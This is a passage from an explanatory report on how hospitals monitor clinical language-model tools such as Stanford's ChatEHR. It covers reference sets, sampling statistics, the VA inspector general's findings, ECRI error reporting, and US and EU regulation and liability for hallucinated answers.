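A tool can pass one of these checks and fail another. Suppose the laboratory renames a data field, and potassium results stop reaching the model. The software still produces fluent summaries, and response times and error codes look normal. To catch such faults, Stanford periodically re-extracts some test patients' records and compares them with the original copies.

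The monitoring plan for each tool names the measures, their review dates, the people who must act when a measure changes, and what they should do. If nobody is assigned to respond, a dashboard can show a rising error rate for months without anyone acting on it.

Coverage is uneven even at Stanford. Stanford Medicine's *Stanford Health Care Launches Innovative AI Tool to Screen Sequoia Patients* (2025) announced the hospital's first home-built language-model tool for routine care, which screens for patients who could move to a unit for less serious cases. Shah and colleagues have no performance figure for the tool because it launched before Stanford consistently collected clinicians' feedback.

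Impact is especially hard to measure for a chat tool. Stanford estimates that ChatEHR could save $2.2 million of staff time a year, assuming each query saves ten minutes. If each query saved 3.6 minutes, the time clinicians saved per task in Duke's trial of Scout, the estimate would be about $0.8 million.

### Fixed tasks and open questions

An automation gives the model the same instructions and the same types of data every time, so a hospital can collect cases with known answers. Stanford builds a reference set of these cases for each new automation. Each case contains a patient's record, the prompt and an answer that clinicians have agreed on. When a vendor updates or retires a model, Stanford reruns the set and uses the scores to choose the next model.

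Suppose a reference set for surgical infections contains 40 patients with an infection and 400 without. The old model flags 38 of the infected patients and 60 of the uninfected ones. A new model flags the same 38 infected patients, but 90 uninfected ones. It is no less safe, but reviewers would have to read 30 more charts of uninfected patients. Because both models process the same charts, the team can examine the patients whom the two models classify differently.

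Reference sets go out of date as patients and note templates change. Stanford adds cases from daily use, based on clinicians' verdicts on the output. But clinicians mostly see the patients the software flags, so an infection it misses may never enter the set. The team could reduce this problem by also reviewing a random sample of patients the software did not flag. For model judges, *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) similarly recommends pairing fixed cases with clinicians' review of fresh ones, including outputs the judge rejected.

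ChatEHR's users can ask anything, so no reference set can cover all their questions. Stanford samples their conversation logs and uses software to sort the queries by task. This produced 849 groups, of which summaries were the largest. The team then chose suitable checks for the common tasks, such as counting unsupported claims in summaries.

This sorting is imprecise. Clinicians who reviewed 100 queries agreed with the software's choice of medical task 73.5% of the time on average, so the error rate for one task probably includes some answers to other kinds of question. Ready-made tests are also incomplete, since only ten of the 20 most common tasks matched one in MedHELM, a collection of medical tests for language models. In *Large language models require a new form of oversight*, Kellogg, Ye and colleagues (2025) propose organizing monitoring around a model's capabilities. One test of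 summarizing, for example, might then serve several tools.

Saint-Luc, the Brussels hospital, fills some of these gaps by having physicians try new models. Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel report that the hospital first tests a new model on medical exam questions and its own standard tasks. Physicians known as "EHR champions" then use it in their daily work for a set period that depends on the size of the change. The hospital uses their feedback to decide whether to give everyone the new model. It also records which version wrote each answer, so staff can trace an error to the right model. These trials should reveal whether a model often misreads French abbreviations, but a handful of physicians are unlikely to see an error that occurs once in a thousand answers.

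### Few users report errors

About 5% of ChatEHR's users rated any of its answers, and two-thirds of the ratings were positive. The share varied from 72.6% for summaries of a patient's history to 95.6% for lists of obstacles to discharge. Such differences can help reviewers decide which kinds of answers to check, but the ratings don't measure the error rate, because users miss some errors.

At Saint-Luc, users rated 5.8% of answers during the pilot and under 1% after the hospital-wide launch. Griot and colleagues suspect that the pilot's volunteers were unusually keen and behaved differently because they were in a study. Rating an answer also takes extra clicks, and a busy doctor has little reason to rate one that is just good enough. Stanford's 5% is a share of users, so it isn't comparable with Saint-Luc's figures.

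After the launch, users rated 190 answers while sending about 20,000 messages, a rating rate of about 1%. If one answer in 500 had contained a serious error, users would have received about 40 such answers and, at that rate, rated fewer than one of them. Even if they were ten times as likely to rate a seriously wrong answer, the hospital would have learned of only about four.

Griot and colleagues therefore suggest sampling conversations or using a second model to look for unsafe answers. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) also says that complaints and serious incidents are unlikely to be enough by themselves. Complaints are still worth collecting because they can expose a fault that nobody thought to test for, such as the pathology results missing from Saint-Luc's search.

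### What a clean sample can show

Suppose reviewers read 719 randomly chosen summaries, the number in Stanford's sample, and find no serious errors. This is a hypothetical result. If the true share of summaries with a serious error is p, the chance of finding none in n summaries is (1−p)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean sample is the one that makes this chance 5%:

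(1−p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 719 summaries, the limit is 3/719, or about 0.4%. ChatEHR wrote roughly 7,200 summaries in the twelve weeks the sample covered, so up to about 30 of them could have contained a serious error.

| Summaries reviewed, with no serious error | Highest plausible rate | Review time at ten minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 17 hours |
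| 719 | 0.4% | 120 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 500 hours |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 5,000 hours |

The calculation is valid only if reviewers notice every serious error. If they notice only half, the limit for 719 summaries doubles to 0.8%. The result also applies only to the version of the tool that was reviewed. After the model changes, the earlier summaries are weaker evidence, and a hospital whose vendor updates the model every few months may never collect 3,000 summaries from one version.

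Reviewers can find more errors in the same time by concentrating on risky answers, such as those about drugs or very long charts. They still need a random sample to estimate the overall error rate, because a sample of only risky answers would overstate it.

### Duke's arrangements

*AI Safety in Health Systems* (Joyce, Economou and Silcox, 2026), a white paper from the Duke-Margolis Institute for Health Policy, recommends that the team introducing a tool include a clinical owner who knows the work it will affect and a technical owner who knows the software. It also recommends that a separate governance team, if possible with no members in common, review the plan. The paper draws on a workshop and on conversations with health systems, developers and regulators.

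| Step | Stanford | Advice from Joyce and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | A data science team in the IT department built ChatEHR | The deployment team defines the tool's uses and risks |
| Review | Staff follow RAIL's risk tiers and assessments | The governance team checks the plan and can ask for changes |
| Approval | Executive leaders approved the ChatEHR rollout | The governance team reports to the hospital's AI governance body |
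| Monitoring | The monitoring plan names who must act | The deployment team names who must act before launch |
| Change of model | The team reruns the reference sets of its automations | A named person manages updates, which may need a new review |
| Withdrawal | Monitoring results inform the decision | Staff follow a plan written before launch |

The people who build ChatEHR at Stanford also help evaluate it. They know the software in detail but may be more forgiving than outsiders. Separating builders from evaluators, as Joyce and colleagues recommend, reduces this risk but requires more people.

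The white paper emphasizes planning before launch. The deployment team should list the ways the tool could harm patients, judge how likely and severe each one is, and propose a safeguard. For a general chat tool, the team should define a range of permitted uses and test the tool across it. The plan should also set safety thresholds and describe how staff will work if the tool goes offline.

Duke Health assigns every AI tool a clinical owner and a model owner. Its regular system for reporting patient safety events has an AI flag. When someone uses the flag, a clinician with AI expertise and a member of the governance team join the usual review, record the cause and severity, and work with the owners on a fix. Serious events go to the leaders of AI governance. A separate database collects lesser complaints, such as a confusing screen, and dashboards show how problems vary by tool and location.

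Adding a flag to a form that staff already use is cheaper than building a second reporting system. But the flag works only if the person filling in the form suspects AI was involved. A nurse who finds a false allergy in a signed note may not know software drafted the note. Joyce and colleagues describe Duke's system but did not measure whether it finds errors sooner, and one of them works in Duke Health's AI governance programme.

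Bryan Health, another system in the white paper, relies more on review before launch. A main group decides whether a proposal needs a full review. Up to five smaller groups then assess those that do, covering clinical care, IT and security, law, quality, and data analysis. Each smaller group has its own 12 questions, and the main group combines the answers into a single risk profile. Bryan Health was still working out how to monitor tools after launch.

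This gap is common. *Artificial Intelligence Governance in Health Systems* found that 16 of 19 published governance frameworks stressed monitoring and maintenance. Yet most institutions in the interview study *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* used improvised methods. One informatics leader recalled that their hospital had monitored nothing about five years earlier, and had started by asking for a check at least once a year.

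### Tools from vendors

A hospital has less to inspect when it buys a tool than when it builds one. *Most health systems lack dedicated AI testing platforms*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that more than 90% of health systems use AI from outside companies, but only 44% have a dedicated platform for testing it before rollout.

Basic facts about a vendor's tool can help a hospital predict what it will miss. Kahl and colleagues list the types of note that Epic's early summary tool read, and a hospital could predict from that list alone that the tool would miss many laboratory results. Joyce and colleagues advise hospitals to ask vendors for known risks and test results, and to require notice of any update that could affect safety. They also want hospitals to be told when a vendor adds AI to software they already own.

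Hospitals can check for unannounced model changes by giving the tool the same requests about the same test charts every month. They should compare the number of errors, not the wording. Epic's IP Insights often produced a different summary when researchers asked for a new one, so a change in wording doesn't mean the vendor has changed the model.

OpenAI's link between ChatGPT for Healthcare and Epic, announced in September 2026, gives hospitals audit logs, control over which staff have access, and answers that cite the supporting parts of the chart. According to OpenAI's *Using the Epic plugin with ChatGPT and Codex*, an administrator reviews the configuration and publishes the plugin to chosen users, who connect their own Epic accounts. OpenAI also issues separate credentials for a non-production version of Epic, so a hospital can test the connection before using it in patient care.

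OpenAI reports that physicians rated 99.1% of responses safe, based on 4,363 ratings across 27 uses such as medication review and handoff summaries. If the remaining 0.9% also applied to the 23,633 responses that ChatEHR wrote in its first twelve weeks, about 210 of them would not count as safe. The average also covers very different tasks. With about 160 ratings per use, even a use with no unsafe ratings could have a true unsafe rate of almost 2%. A hospital planning to use the tool for medication review should therefore test that task on its own charts.

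Bruce (2026), in *What CIOs need to trust ChatGPT's Epic integration*, reports that five hospital leaders support the integration conditionally, including Craig Kwiatkowski of Cedars-Sinai, one of the launch partners. UCSF Health, another launch partner, has asked frontline teams to validate the tool in practice and help decide where it is most useful.

### Refused and unapproved uses

In *The AI tools health systems still won't deploy* (Bruce, 2026), technology leaders at Mass General Brigham, Reid Health and elsewhere discuss the uses of AI they still rule out. Many hospitals are wary of AI that works without human review. In a survey reported in *Hospitals hesitant to adopt fully autonomous AI* (Becker's Hospital Review), 62.5% of respondents named misinterpreted data as the top risk of such systems, and 75% relied on people to validate AI output. All the reported percentages are multiples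 of 12.5, so the survey may have had as few as eight respondents.

Hospitals may also delay a tool because their data aren't ready. In *The AI tools that health systems retired in '25* (Becker's Hospital Review), the chief information officer of Nationwide Children's Hospital says the hospital held back connectors for Copilot and ChatGPT until it had finished security work on its shared files.

These decisions have little effect if staff use unapproved tools. Wrong answers from such tools are also hard to investigate, because the hospital may have no log of the question or record of the model version, and it may have no way to warn other users. Joyce and colleagues recommend a searchable inventory of every clinical AI tool, listing each tool's purpose, permitted users and responsible person. Staff also need a good alternative, such as Stanford's SecureGPT, so they have less reason to paste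 a patient's chart into a public chatbot.

### Hospitals with few staff

Stanford spends only about $1,500 a month on the models behind ChatEHR's chat tool, but its programme also needs engineers, data scientists and clinicians. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement notes that some organizations make a clinician, a data scientist and an IT specialist jointly responsible for each model, and that most health systems lack the staff or money for comprehensive monitoring. Stanford's chief data scientist, Nigam Shah, raised the same concern about AI in Scientific American, asking, "if it increases the cost of care by 20%, is that viable?"

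A small hospital can limit the work by approving fewer uses. A tool that only finds hospital policies needs much less monitoring than one that summarizes charts. Joyce and colleagues accept simple user feedback and occasional reviews for lower-risk tools and reserve closer monitoring for higher-risk ones.

A clinician could review 60 random summaries a month from a chart summary tool, which would take about ten hours. If a year of reviews found no serious errors, the highest plausible rate of such errors would be 0.4%, provided the tool hadn't changed. Ten hospitals with the same tool could together review 600 summaries in a single month, and if they found no serious errors, the limit would be 0.5%. The combined figure would be less reliable if the hospitals had set up the tool differently, and it could hide a problem at one of them.

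The American College of Radiology already collects data automatically on certain AI tools from participating organizations and sends each organization a report on its own results. Joyce and colleagues suggest similar registries for other tools. They warn that without technical support for poorer health systems, an "AI divide" will grow between communities.

### Switching a tool off

Hospitals withdraw tools for many reasons. Stanford replaced its discharge summary tool with a vendor's version. Nationwide Children's relaunched a service desk chatbot after its opt-out feature failed and left users with poor service. A hospital can also remove only the dangerous part of a tool. The developers of the Taiwanese nursing tool, for example, stopped using a model for vital signs.

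Joyce and colleagues want each hospital to define, before launch, safety thresholds and a plan for pausing the tool, but they leave the numbers to the hospital. *Scalable Agile Framework for Execution in AI*, written for small and medium-sized companies, recommends an alert when accuracy differs by more than 10% between groups of patients, or when a standard measure of change in the input data exceeds 0.25. Data scientists, clinicians and ethics experts then decide whether to retrain the model, recalibrate it or change the workflow around it. Neither alert would necessarily detect a rise in hallucinations, which can happen when a vendor changes the model and the patients stay the same.

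A hospital could write a threshold for serious errors instead. Suppose it reviews 300 random answers a month and pauses the tool if two or more contain a serious error:

| True rate of serious errors | Chance that a month's sample triggers a pause |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 4% |
| 0.4% | 34% |
| 1% | 80% |

If the hospital considers an error rate of 0.1% acceptable, this rule would pause a tool with that rate about once every two years. A tool with a 1% error rate would have a 96% chance of being paused within two months. Pausing after a single error would catch bad tools sooner, but it would also pause the acceptable tool about one month in four. A hospital may still want an immediate pause for certain errors, such as showing one patient's allergies in another patient's chart.

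After a hospital switches off a tool, the text the tool wrote stays in patients' records. If reviewers discover that one version often wrote "no known allergies" when its search had failed, the hospital has to find the notes that contain text from that version and correct them. It can do this only if it recorded which version wrote each answer and where clinicians used it.

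## Error reporting and outside oversight

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) gave its clinicians AI chat tools but could not tell which patient notes the tools had helped write. Its inspector general, an independent watchdog inside the department, reported this in 2026 and found no record of any AI-related errors. Outside bodies now collect reports of such errors and publish advice on preventing them. Most of the advice is voluntary, and the few binding rules rarely address whether an answer is true.

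### What the inspector found at Veterans Affairs

The review began in October 2025 and covered two tools that staff may use with patient information: VA GPT, which the department built, and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat. Both work much like Stanford's SecureGPT, and a doctor can copy their answers into the patient's record.

VA OIG's *Review of VHA's Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a warning published in January before the review was finished, found that VA's health service had no formal way to identify, track or resolve risks from generative AI tools. Two small teams ran the AI work through an informal collaboration, and neither had consulted the department's National Center for Patient Safety before giving clinicians the tools. The center's AI lead had managed to get only one meeting on AI with the health service's digital office.

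The full report, VA OIG's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026), followed in June. VA couldn't measure how much clinical work staff did with the tools, so the inspectors examined an application that two employees had built for sharing prompts. Of its 135 prompts, 79 were clinical. Staff had written 56 of these to produce clinical notes, 17 to summarize information and six for other purposes. A prompt can be shared and never used, so these figures don't measure the proportion of conversations that concerned patients. They are still good evidence that staff wanted general chat tools to do work that ends up in the medical record.

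VA offered tips on writing prompts but didn't test the ones staff shared. A shared prompt could help hundreds of colleagues or spread the same mistake among them. The inspectors cited error rates reported by Asgari and colleagues and recommended testing prompts systematically. Those rates came from mock consultations and different software, so they aren't estimates of VA's own.

The inspectors' strongest finding concerns how VA classified the tools. A 2025 memo from the Office of Management and Budget, which sets rules for federal agencies, requires extra safeguards for "high-impact" AI. The term covers AI that serves as a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on people's health and safety, among other things. For such tools, an agency must:

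- test the tool before launch and assess its likely impact
- monitor its performance and any harm
- train its users and provide human oversight
- offer remedies or appeals
- consult users and the public

VA applied these safeguards to Ambient AI Scribe, a pilot tool that listens to clinical visits and drafts notes, but not to VA GPT or Copilot Chat. A doctor could paste a visit transcript into either chat tool and get much the same kind of note. VA couldn't explain the different treatment by arguing that a draft reviewed by a clinician is never the principal basis for a decision, because clinicians review the scribe's drafts too.

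### Why finding no reports proves little

VA and the military share an incident database, the Joint Patient Safety Reporting system, which receives about 180,000 reports a year. VA OIG searched it for any mention of AI and found none.

The reporting form had no category for AI. The National Center for Patient Safety had asked for one in 2025, but the Defense Health Agency, its partner in running the reporting system, had not made a formal decision. The center's AI lead told the inspectors that a safety manager might classify a report by what happened to the patient and never identify the tool's role. For example, if software wrote a false "no known allergies" that led to a penicillin reaction, the report might describe only a medication error, without mentioning the software.

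TechTarget cites federal inspector general data indicating that about half of patient safety events go unreported. HIT Consultant (2026) reports that ECRI, a patient-safety organisation, found a "culture of blame" that discourages healthcare workers from raising concerns.

These gaps multiply. Suppose the chat tools contributed to 100 harmful events in a year. Staff report half of them, recognize AI's role in one in 20 of those, and mention it in half of the cases they recognize. The chance that a given event produces a report mentioning AI is

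0.5 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.0125

The chance that none of the 100 events does so is 0.9875¹⁰⁰, or about 28%. An empty search is therefore consistent with 100 harmful events a year, and with many more if staff recognize AI's role less often.

The absence of any mention of AI in such a large database also suggests that the reporting system was missing AI errors, whatever their true number. Even an excellent tool usually attracts some complaints, and staff could have mentioned AI in reports about harmless mistakes or near misses.

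### Fast access or more safeguards

VA's AI leaders had chosen light oversight. They compared the chat tools to search engines and made users responsible for checking answers. One leader told VA OIG that the guidance was to "push risk management down to the lowest reasonable level". This was a fair reading of part of the 2025 memo, which tells agencies to remove bureaucratic requirements that hold back innovation.

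The inspectors called the search engine comparison flawed. A search engine finds existing pages, whereas a chat tool combines and rewrites its sources into new text, such as a note for a patient's record. They also pointed out that the same memo requires safeguards in proportion to the expected risk.

The leaders' position has more merit than the search engine comparison suggests. No hospital can test every question a general chat tool might receive, and if VA had withheld the tools until it had tested every use, some staff would probably have pasted patient information into public chatbots. But notes and summaries accounted for 73 of the 79 clinical prompts, so VA could have tested prompts for those two tasks and still let staff use the tools for ordinary office work.

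The inspectors themselves used Copilot Chat to review interview transcripts and other evidence. They used standardized prompts that colleagues had reviewed and evaluated, then checked the output against the original material. VA had no comparable process for the clinical prompts its staff shared.

The report made three recommendations to the head of VA's health service:

- Define which clinical uses of general chat tools are permissible, who oversees them and how to reduce the risks.
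- Evaluate whether the safeguards for high-impact tools, such as the scribe, should also cover chat tools used in clinical work.
- Build the monitoring of AI risks into existing patient safety programmes, and train staff to recognize and report AI-related events.

VA agreed with the second and third, and "in principle" with the first. It set April 2027 as the target date for all three, 15 months after the January warning. At the usual rate, the incident database will receive about 225,000 more reports in those 15 months.

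By June 2026 VA had put the patient safety center on a committee that assesses AI, and had added safety information to the support materials for upcoming AI products. The center was also working with the Defense Health Agency to add an AI category to the reporting system in a future update. VA promised guidance on testing and monitoring, with penalties for inappropriate use. These are sensible steps, but the new category, like Duke's AI flag, will depend on staff suspecting that AI was involved. VA also promised "transparency mechanisms" but did not commit to labelling AI-written text in the record, which would do more to help staff recognize these errors.

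### Reporting errors to ECRI

A hospital that records its own AI errors can still miss a fault that appears only once or twice at each of 50 hospitals. ECRI tries to find such faults through its Problem Reporting Network, which has taken reports about medical devices since 1972 and began accepting reports of AI errors in August 2026.

Clinicians, hospitals and health systems can report any suspected AI error to ECRI for free, including one caught before it reached a patient. ECRI says its clinical and engineering experts investigate each report and tell the sender what they found. If they identify a hazard, they warn manufacturers, healthcare providers and regulators. According to ECRI's *Report A Device or Clinical AI Problem*, it also keeps each report in its databases and may publish an alert.

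ECRI describes the channel as confidential, but confidentiality is weaker than legal privilege. Under the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005, courts generally can't make a hospital hand over safety analyses prepared for a federally certified patient safety organization. This privilege doesn't cover the patient's original record. ECRI also runs one of these organizations, with more than 8 million reports, but presents it as a separate programme and doesn't claim privilege for reports to the Problem Reporting Network. A hospital that fears a lawsuit should ask its lawyers which channel to use.

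AI errors are harder to investigate than faulty equipment. An engineer can take apart a broken infusion pump, but a model may give a different answer when someone repeats the question. A useful report would therefore include the question, the answer, the passages the model received, the version of the tool and the correct fact, with the patient's identity removed. If a report says only "The AI got the allergy wrong", investigators can't tell whether the search missed the right note or the model failed to use it. Hospitals that don't keep logs will struggle to supply these details.

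ECRI also surveyed 124 people, mostly leaders in quality, safety, risk or compliance. In the previous year, 31% had encountered an AI output they believed was wrong or misleading, 34% had not, and 35% were unsure. Nine percent reported that an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care. The survey is too small and selective to estimate a national rate, and it covered many kinds of AI besides language models. The share who were unsure may be the most informative result, because a hospital would expect people in these roles to know.

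ECRI's reports won't provide an error rate either. If the network receives 40 reports about one summary tool and five about another, the first may be worse, or it may have ten times as many users. The reports are better for discovering a type of error that other hospitals can look for.

By November 2026 ECRI had begun receiving reports about AI, according to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026). The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, had also given ECRI a contract to help develop a way to evaluate AI devices in everyday use. ECRI was looking for hospitals to take part, but its chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, gave no timetable. The contract concerns devices, so it may not cover the many chat and summary tools that the FDA doesn't regulate.

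Schabacker also questioned how much protection a quick human review provides. He wants hospitals to decide in advance who has the authority to intervene when a tool fails.

### What accreditors and professional bodies advise

The Joint Commission, which accredits many US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, an industry and research group, published joint guidance on the responsible use of AI in September 2025. VA OIG summarizes the guidance as listing seven elements of responsible use: formal governance, privacy and transparency, data security, quality monitoring, voluntary and blinded reporting of safety events, assessment of risk and bias, and staff training.

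The guidance is voluntary and doesn't set a maximum error rate. The two organizations also announced detailed playbooks and an optional certification for hospitals. The Joint Commission's advice carries extra weight because it accredits hospitals, but its influence has limits. It accredits VA hospitals, yet in early 2026, months after the guidance appeared, VA was still not monitoring the clinical output of its chat tools or collecting reports about AI errors.

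The federal SAFER guides are eight checklists for the safe use of electronic health records. The 2025 edition covers generative AI and calls for "real-world testing and monitoring with local data" and for AI experts, such as data scientists, on oversight committees. Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, requires hospitals in its record-software programme to assess themselves against the guides every year. They must complete the assessment honestly, but they don't have to adopt the practices.

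Most such advice assumes that a clinician reads what the software writes. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails*, an April 2026 guide for academic medical centers, argues that most of these centers' governance frameworks were designed for AI that advises rather than acts. An agent might submit an insurance request or update a medication list while a human nominally supervises it but doesn't approve each step. If a failed search leads the agent to enter "no known allergies" in the allergy list, the error may become part of the patient's record before any clinician sees it.

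The American Medical Association (AMA) issued a framework for AI agents in healthcare in October 2026. Vaidya (2026) reports in *AMA releases governance framework for agentic AI in healthcare* that the framework is based on the principle that an agent performing clinical tasks must have evidence behind it and keep performing well. The framework includes four questions about which tasks an agent may perform, in what situations, and who is accountable for its actions. A hospital could answer them differently for each task. For example, it might let an agent draft a potassium order for a doctor to sign but never place the order itself.

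The AMA framework has no legal force, and Vaidya describes it as one of several guidance efforts by industry groups in the absence of federal regulation of agents. The AMA has also resolved to work with regulators, developers and medical societies on standards for how decision-support tools attribute and validate their evidence. Standards that require developers to test whether a cited passage supports the claim, not just whether a link exists, could address the unsupported citations that Kim and colleagues found.

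### What the law requires

Several US rules do bind hospitals, clinicians or software companies:

| Rule | Who must follow it | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Federal certification rule of 2024 | Developers of certified record software | Disclose the purpose, training data and testing of predictive tools they supply |
| Texas law, in force since September 2025 | Clinicians who use AI in diagnosis | Review the records AI creates and tell patients about its use |
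| California law, in force since January 2025 | Hospitals, clinics and physicians' offices | Label AI-written clinical messages to patients, unless a licensed professional has reviewed them |

None of these rules sets a limit on false statements. The Texas and California laws both rely on human review, which misses some errors. The California law also gives clinics a reason to have somebody approve each message quickly, because approved messages don't need the label.

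The certification rule requires disclosures that can help a hospital learn how the developer tested a tool. It covers some language models as well as older kinds of prediction software, but only if the developer of the record software supplies them, so it wouldn't cover a chat tool that a hospital buys separately. In December 2025 the federal health department proposed removing these AI disclosure requirements. A hospital that relies on the disclosures should check whether that change is final, and could ask for the same information in its contract.

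The FDA's authority depends on whether software counts as a medical device. Under a law passed in 2016, software that supports clinicians' decisions is not a device if it meets four conditions:

- It doesn't analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart tracing.
- It displays or analyses medical information about a patient, or other medical information such as guidelines.
- It supports or makes recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating disease.
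- It is meant to let the professional review the basis for each recommendation independently, instead of relying mainly on the software.

In January 2026, the FDA revised its guidance on how it applies these conditions. The earlier version generally treated software as a device if it gave a single recommendation instead of a list of options. The agency now says it won't enforce device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. The guidance doesn't change the law, but it indicates which products the FDA is unlikely to regulate.

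Many hospital AI agents probably fall outside device regulation. A tool that summarizes a chart and links each statement to a note has a good case for exemption under the fourth condition. General chatbots can also fall outside it because their makers don't market them for diagnosis or treatment. ECRI's *Misuse of AI chatbots tops annual list of health technology hazards* notes that clinicians increasingly use chatbots even though regulators don't treat them as medical devices and nobody has validated them for healthcare.

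The fourth condition concerns what the developer intends, not how often clinicians succeed in checking an answer. A summary tool could provide a link for every sentence and qualify for the exemption even if many of the links led to irrelevant passages. The exemption would guard better against hallucinations if developers had to show that clinicians could find the errors.

If a medical device may have caused or contributed to a patient's death, the hospital must report the death to the FDA and the manufacturer. It must normally report serious injuries to the manufacturer. These duties don't apply to software that isn't a medical device, so the FDA might never learn of a death that followed a false chart summary. The AMA has called for the FDA to oversee generative AI, with the level of oversight depending on the risk.

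The European Union regulates more of these tools as medical devices. Software that only stores or retrieves records is usually exempt, but software intended to inform a particular patient's diagnosis or treatment generally counts as a medical device, and most such software needs approval from an outside body. The EU's AI Act adds duties for AI in these devices, including risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. Those duties were due to apply from August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them by up to a year. A general chatbot whose maker doesn't intend it for medical use can fall outside the device rules, much as in the United States.

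### Who is liable for a fabricated answer

Suppose an AI summary lists no known allergies for the pneumonia patient. Her doctor prescribes a penicillin, and she has a severe reaction. In the United States she would normally sue for negligence, and she might have claims against the doctor, the hospital and the company that sold the software.

The claim against the doctor would depend on whether a reasonably careful colleague would have checked the chart. The allergy was in the admission note, so the doctor would have a weak defence, especially if the hospital had told staff to verify AI answers. The defence would be stronger if the only mention of the allergy was in another hospital's letter that the software had failed to load.

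A hospital is usually liable for the negligence of doctors it employs. It can also be negligent itself, for example if it introduced the tool without testing it or ignored reports that the tool omitted patients' allergies. Because many US doctors are not hospital employees, claims about the hospital's own negligence can be more important. VA patients sue the federal government instead of the individual clinician.

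The software company may be the hardest to sue. US courts have disagreed about whether software counts as a product, which affects whether a patient can sue under the law on defective products. The company can also argue that the doctor should have caught the mistake. Its contract with the hospital may require the hospital to check every answer and may determine which of them ultimately pays, but it doesn't bind the patient, who never signed it.

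The patient would also have to prove that the false statement came from the tool and led to the prescription, which is difficult if the hospital can't tell which text the AI wrote. A log of the summary could help her prove this, or help the doctor show that the software had misled them. Reports like VA's don't settle these questions, and VA OIG states that its findings don't define a standard of care or establish legal liability.

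No reported US court decision appears to have settled who is liable when a clinician acts on a language model's hallucinated answer. Malpractice cases take years, and many end in private settlements that set no precedent. For now, lawyers have to reason from cases about older software and ordinary medical negligence.

*Who's responsible when clinical AI goes wrong?* (Muoio, 2026) describes a framework the AMA published in late October 2026 for dividing responsibility for AI decisions, actions and failures among the parties involved. The AMA presents clear accountability as a way to protect patients and support responsible innovation. The AMA represents physicians, so it has an interest in how much blame falls on them. Courts don't have to follow the framework, but lawyers can cite professional guidance as evidence of what counts as careful practice.

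In *For health AI to work, physicians and patients have to trust it*, the AMA criticized a federal nondiscrimination rule because it could penalize physicians who rely on algorithms that produce discriminatory harm. That rule wouldn't cover most hallucinations, because an invented allergy or operation is not in itself discriminatory.

Agents that act on their own will make liability harder to assign. The usual argument for blaming the doctor is that the doctor read the answer and chose to follow it. That argument fails if an agent changes the medication list without approval. Responsibility would then probably shift towards the hospital that allowed it to act and the company that built it.

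A new EU directive on defective products will make it easier to sue software companies. It expressly covers software, including AI, and applies to products that go on sale or into service after December 9, 2026. An injured patient must still prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the company was careless. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is likely to be right. A patient harmed by a false summary might therefore win without explaining why the model wrote it.
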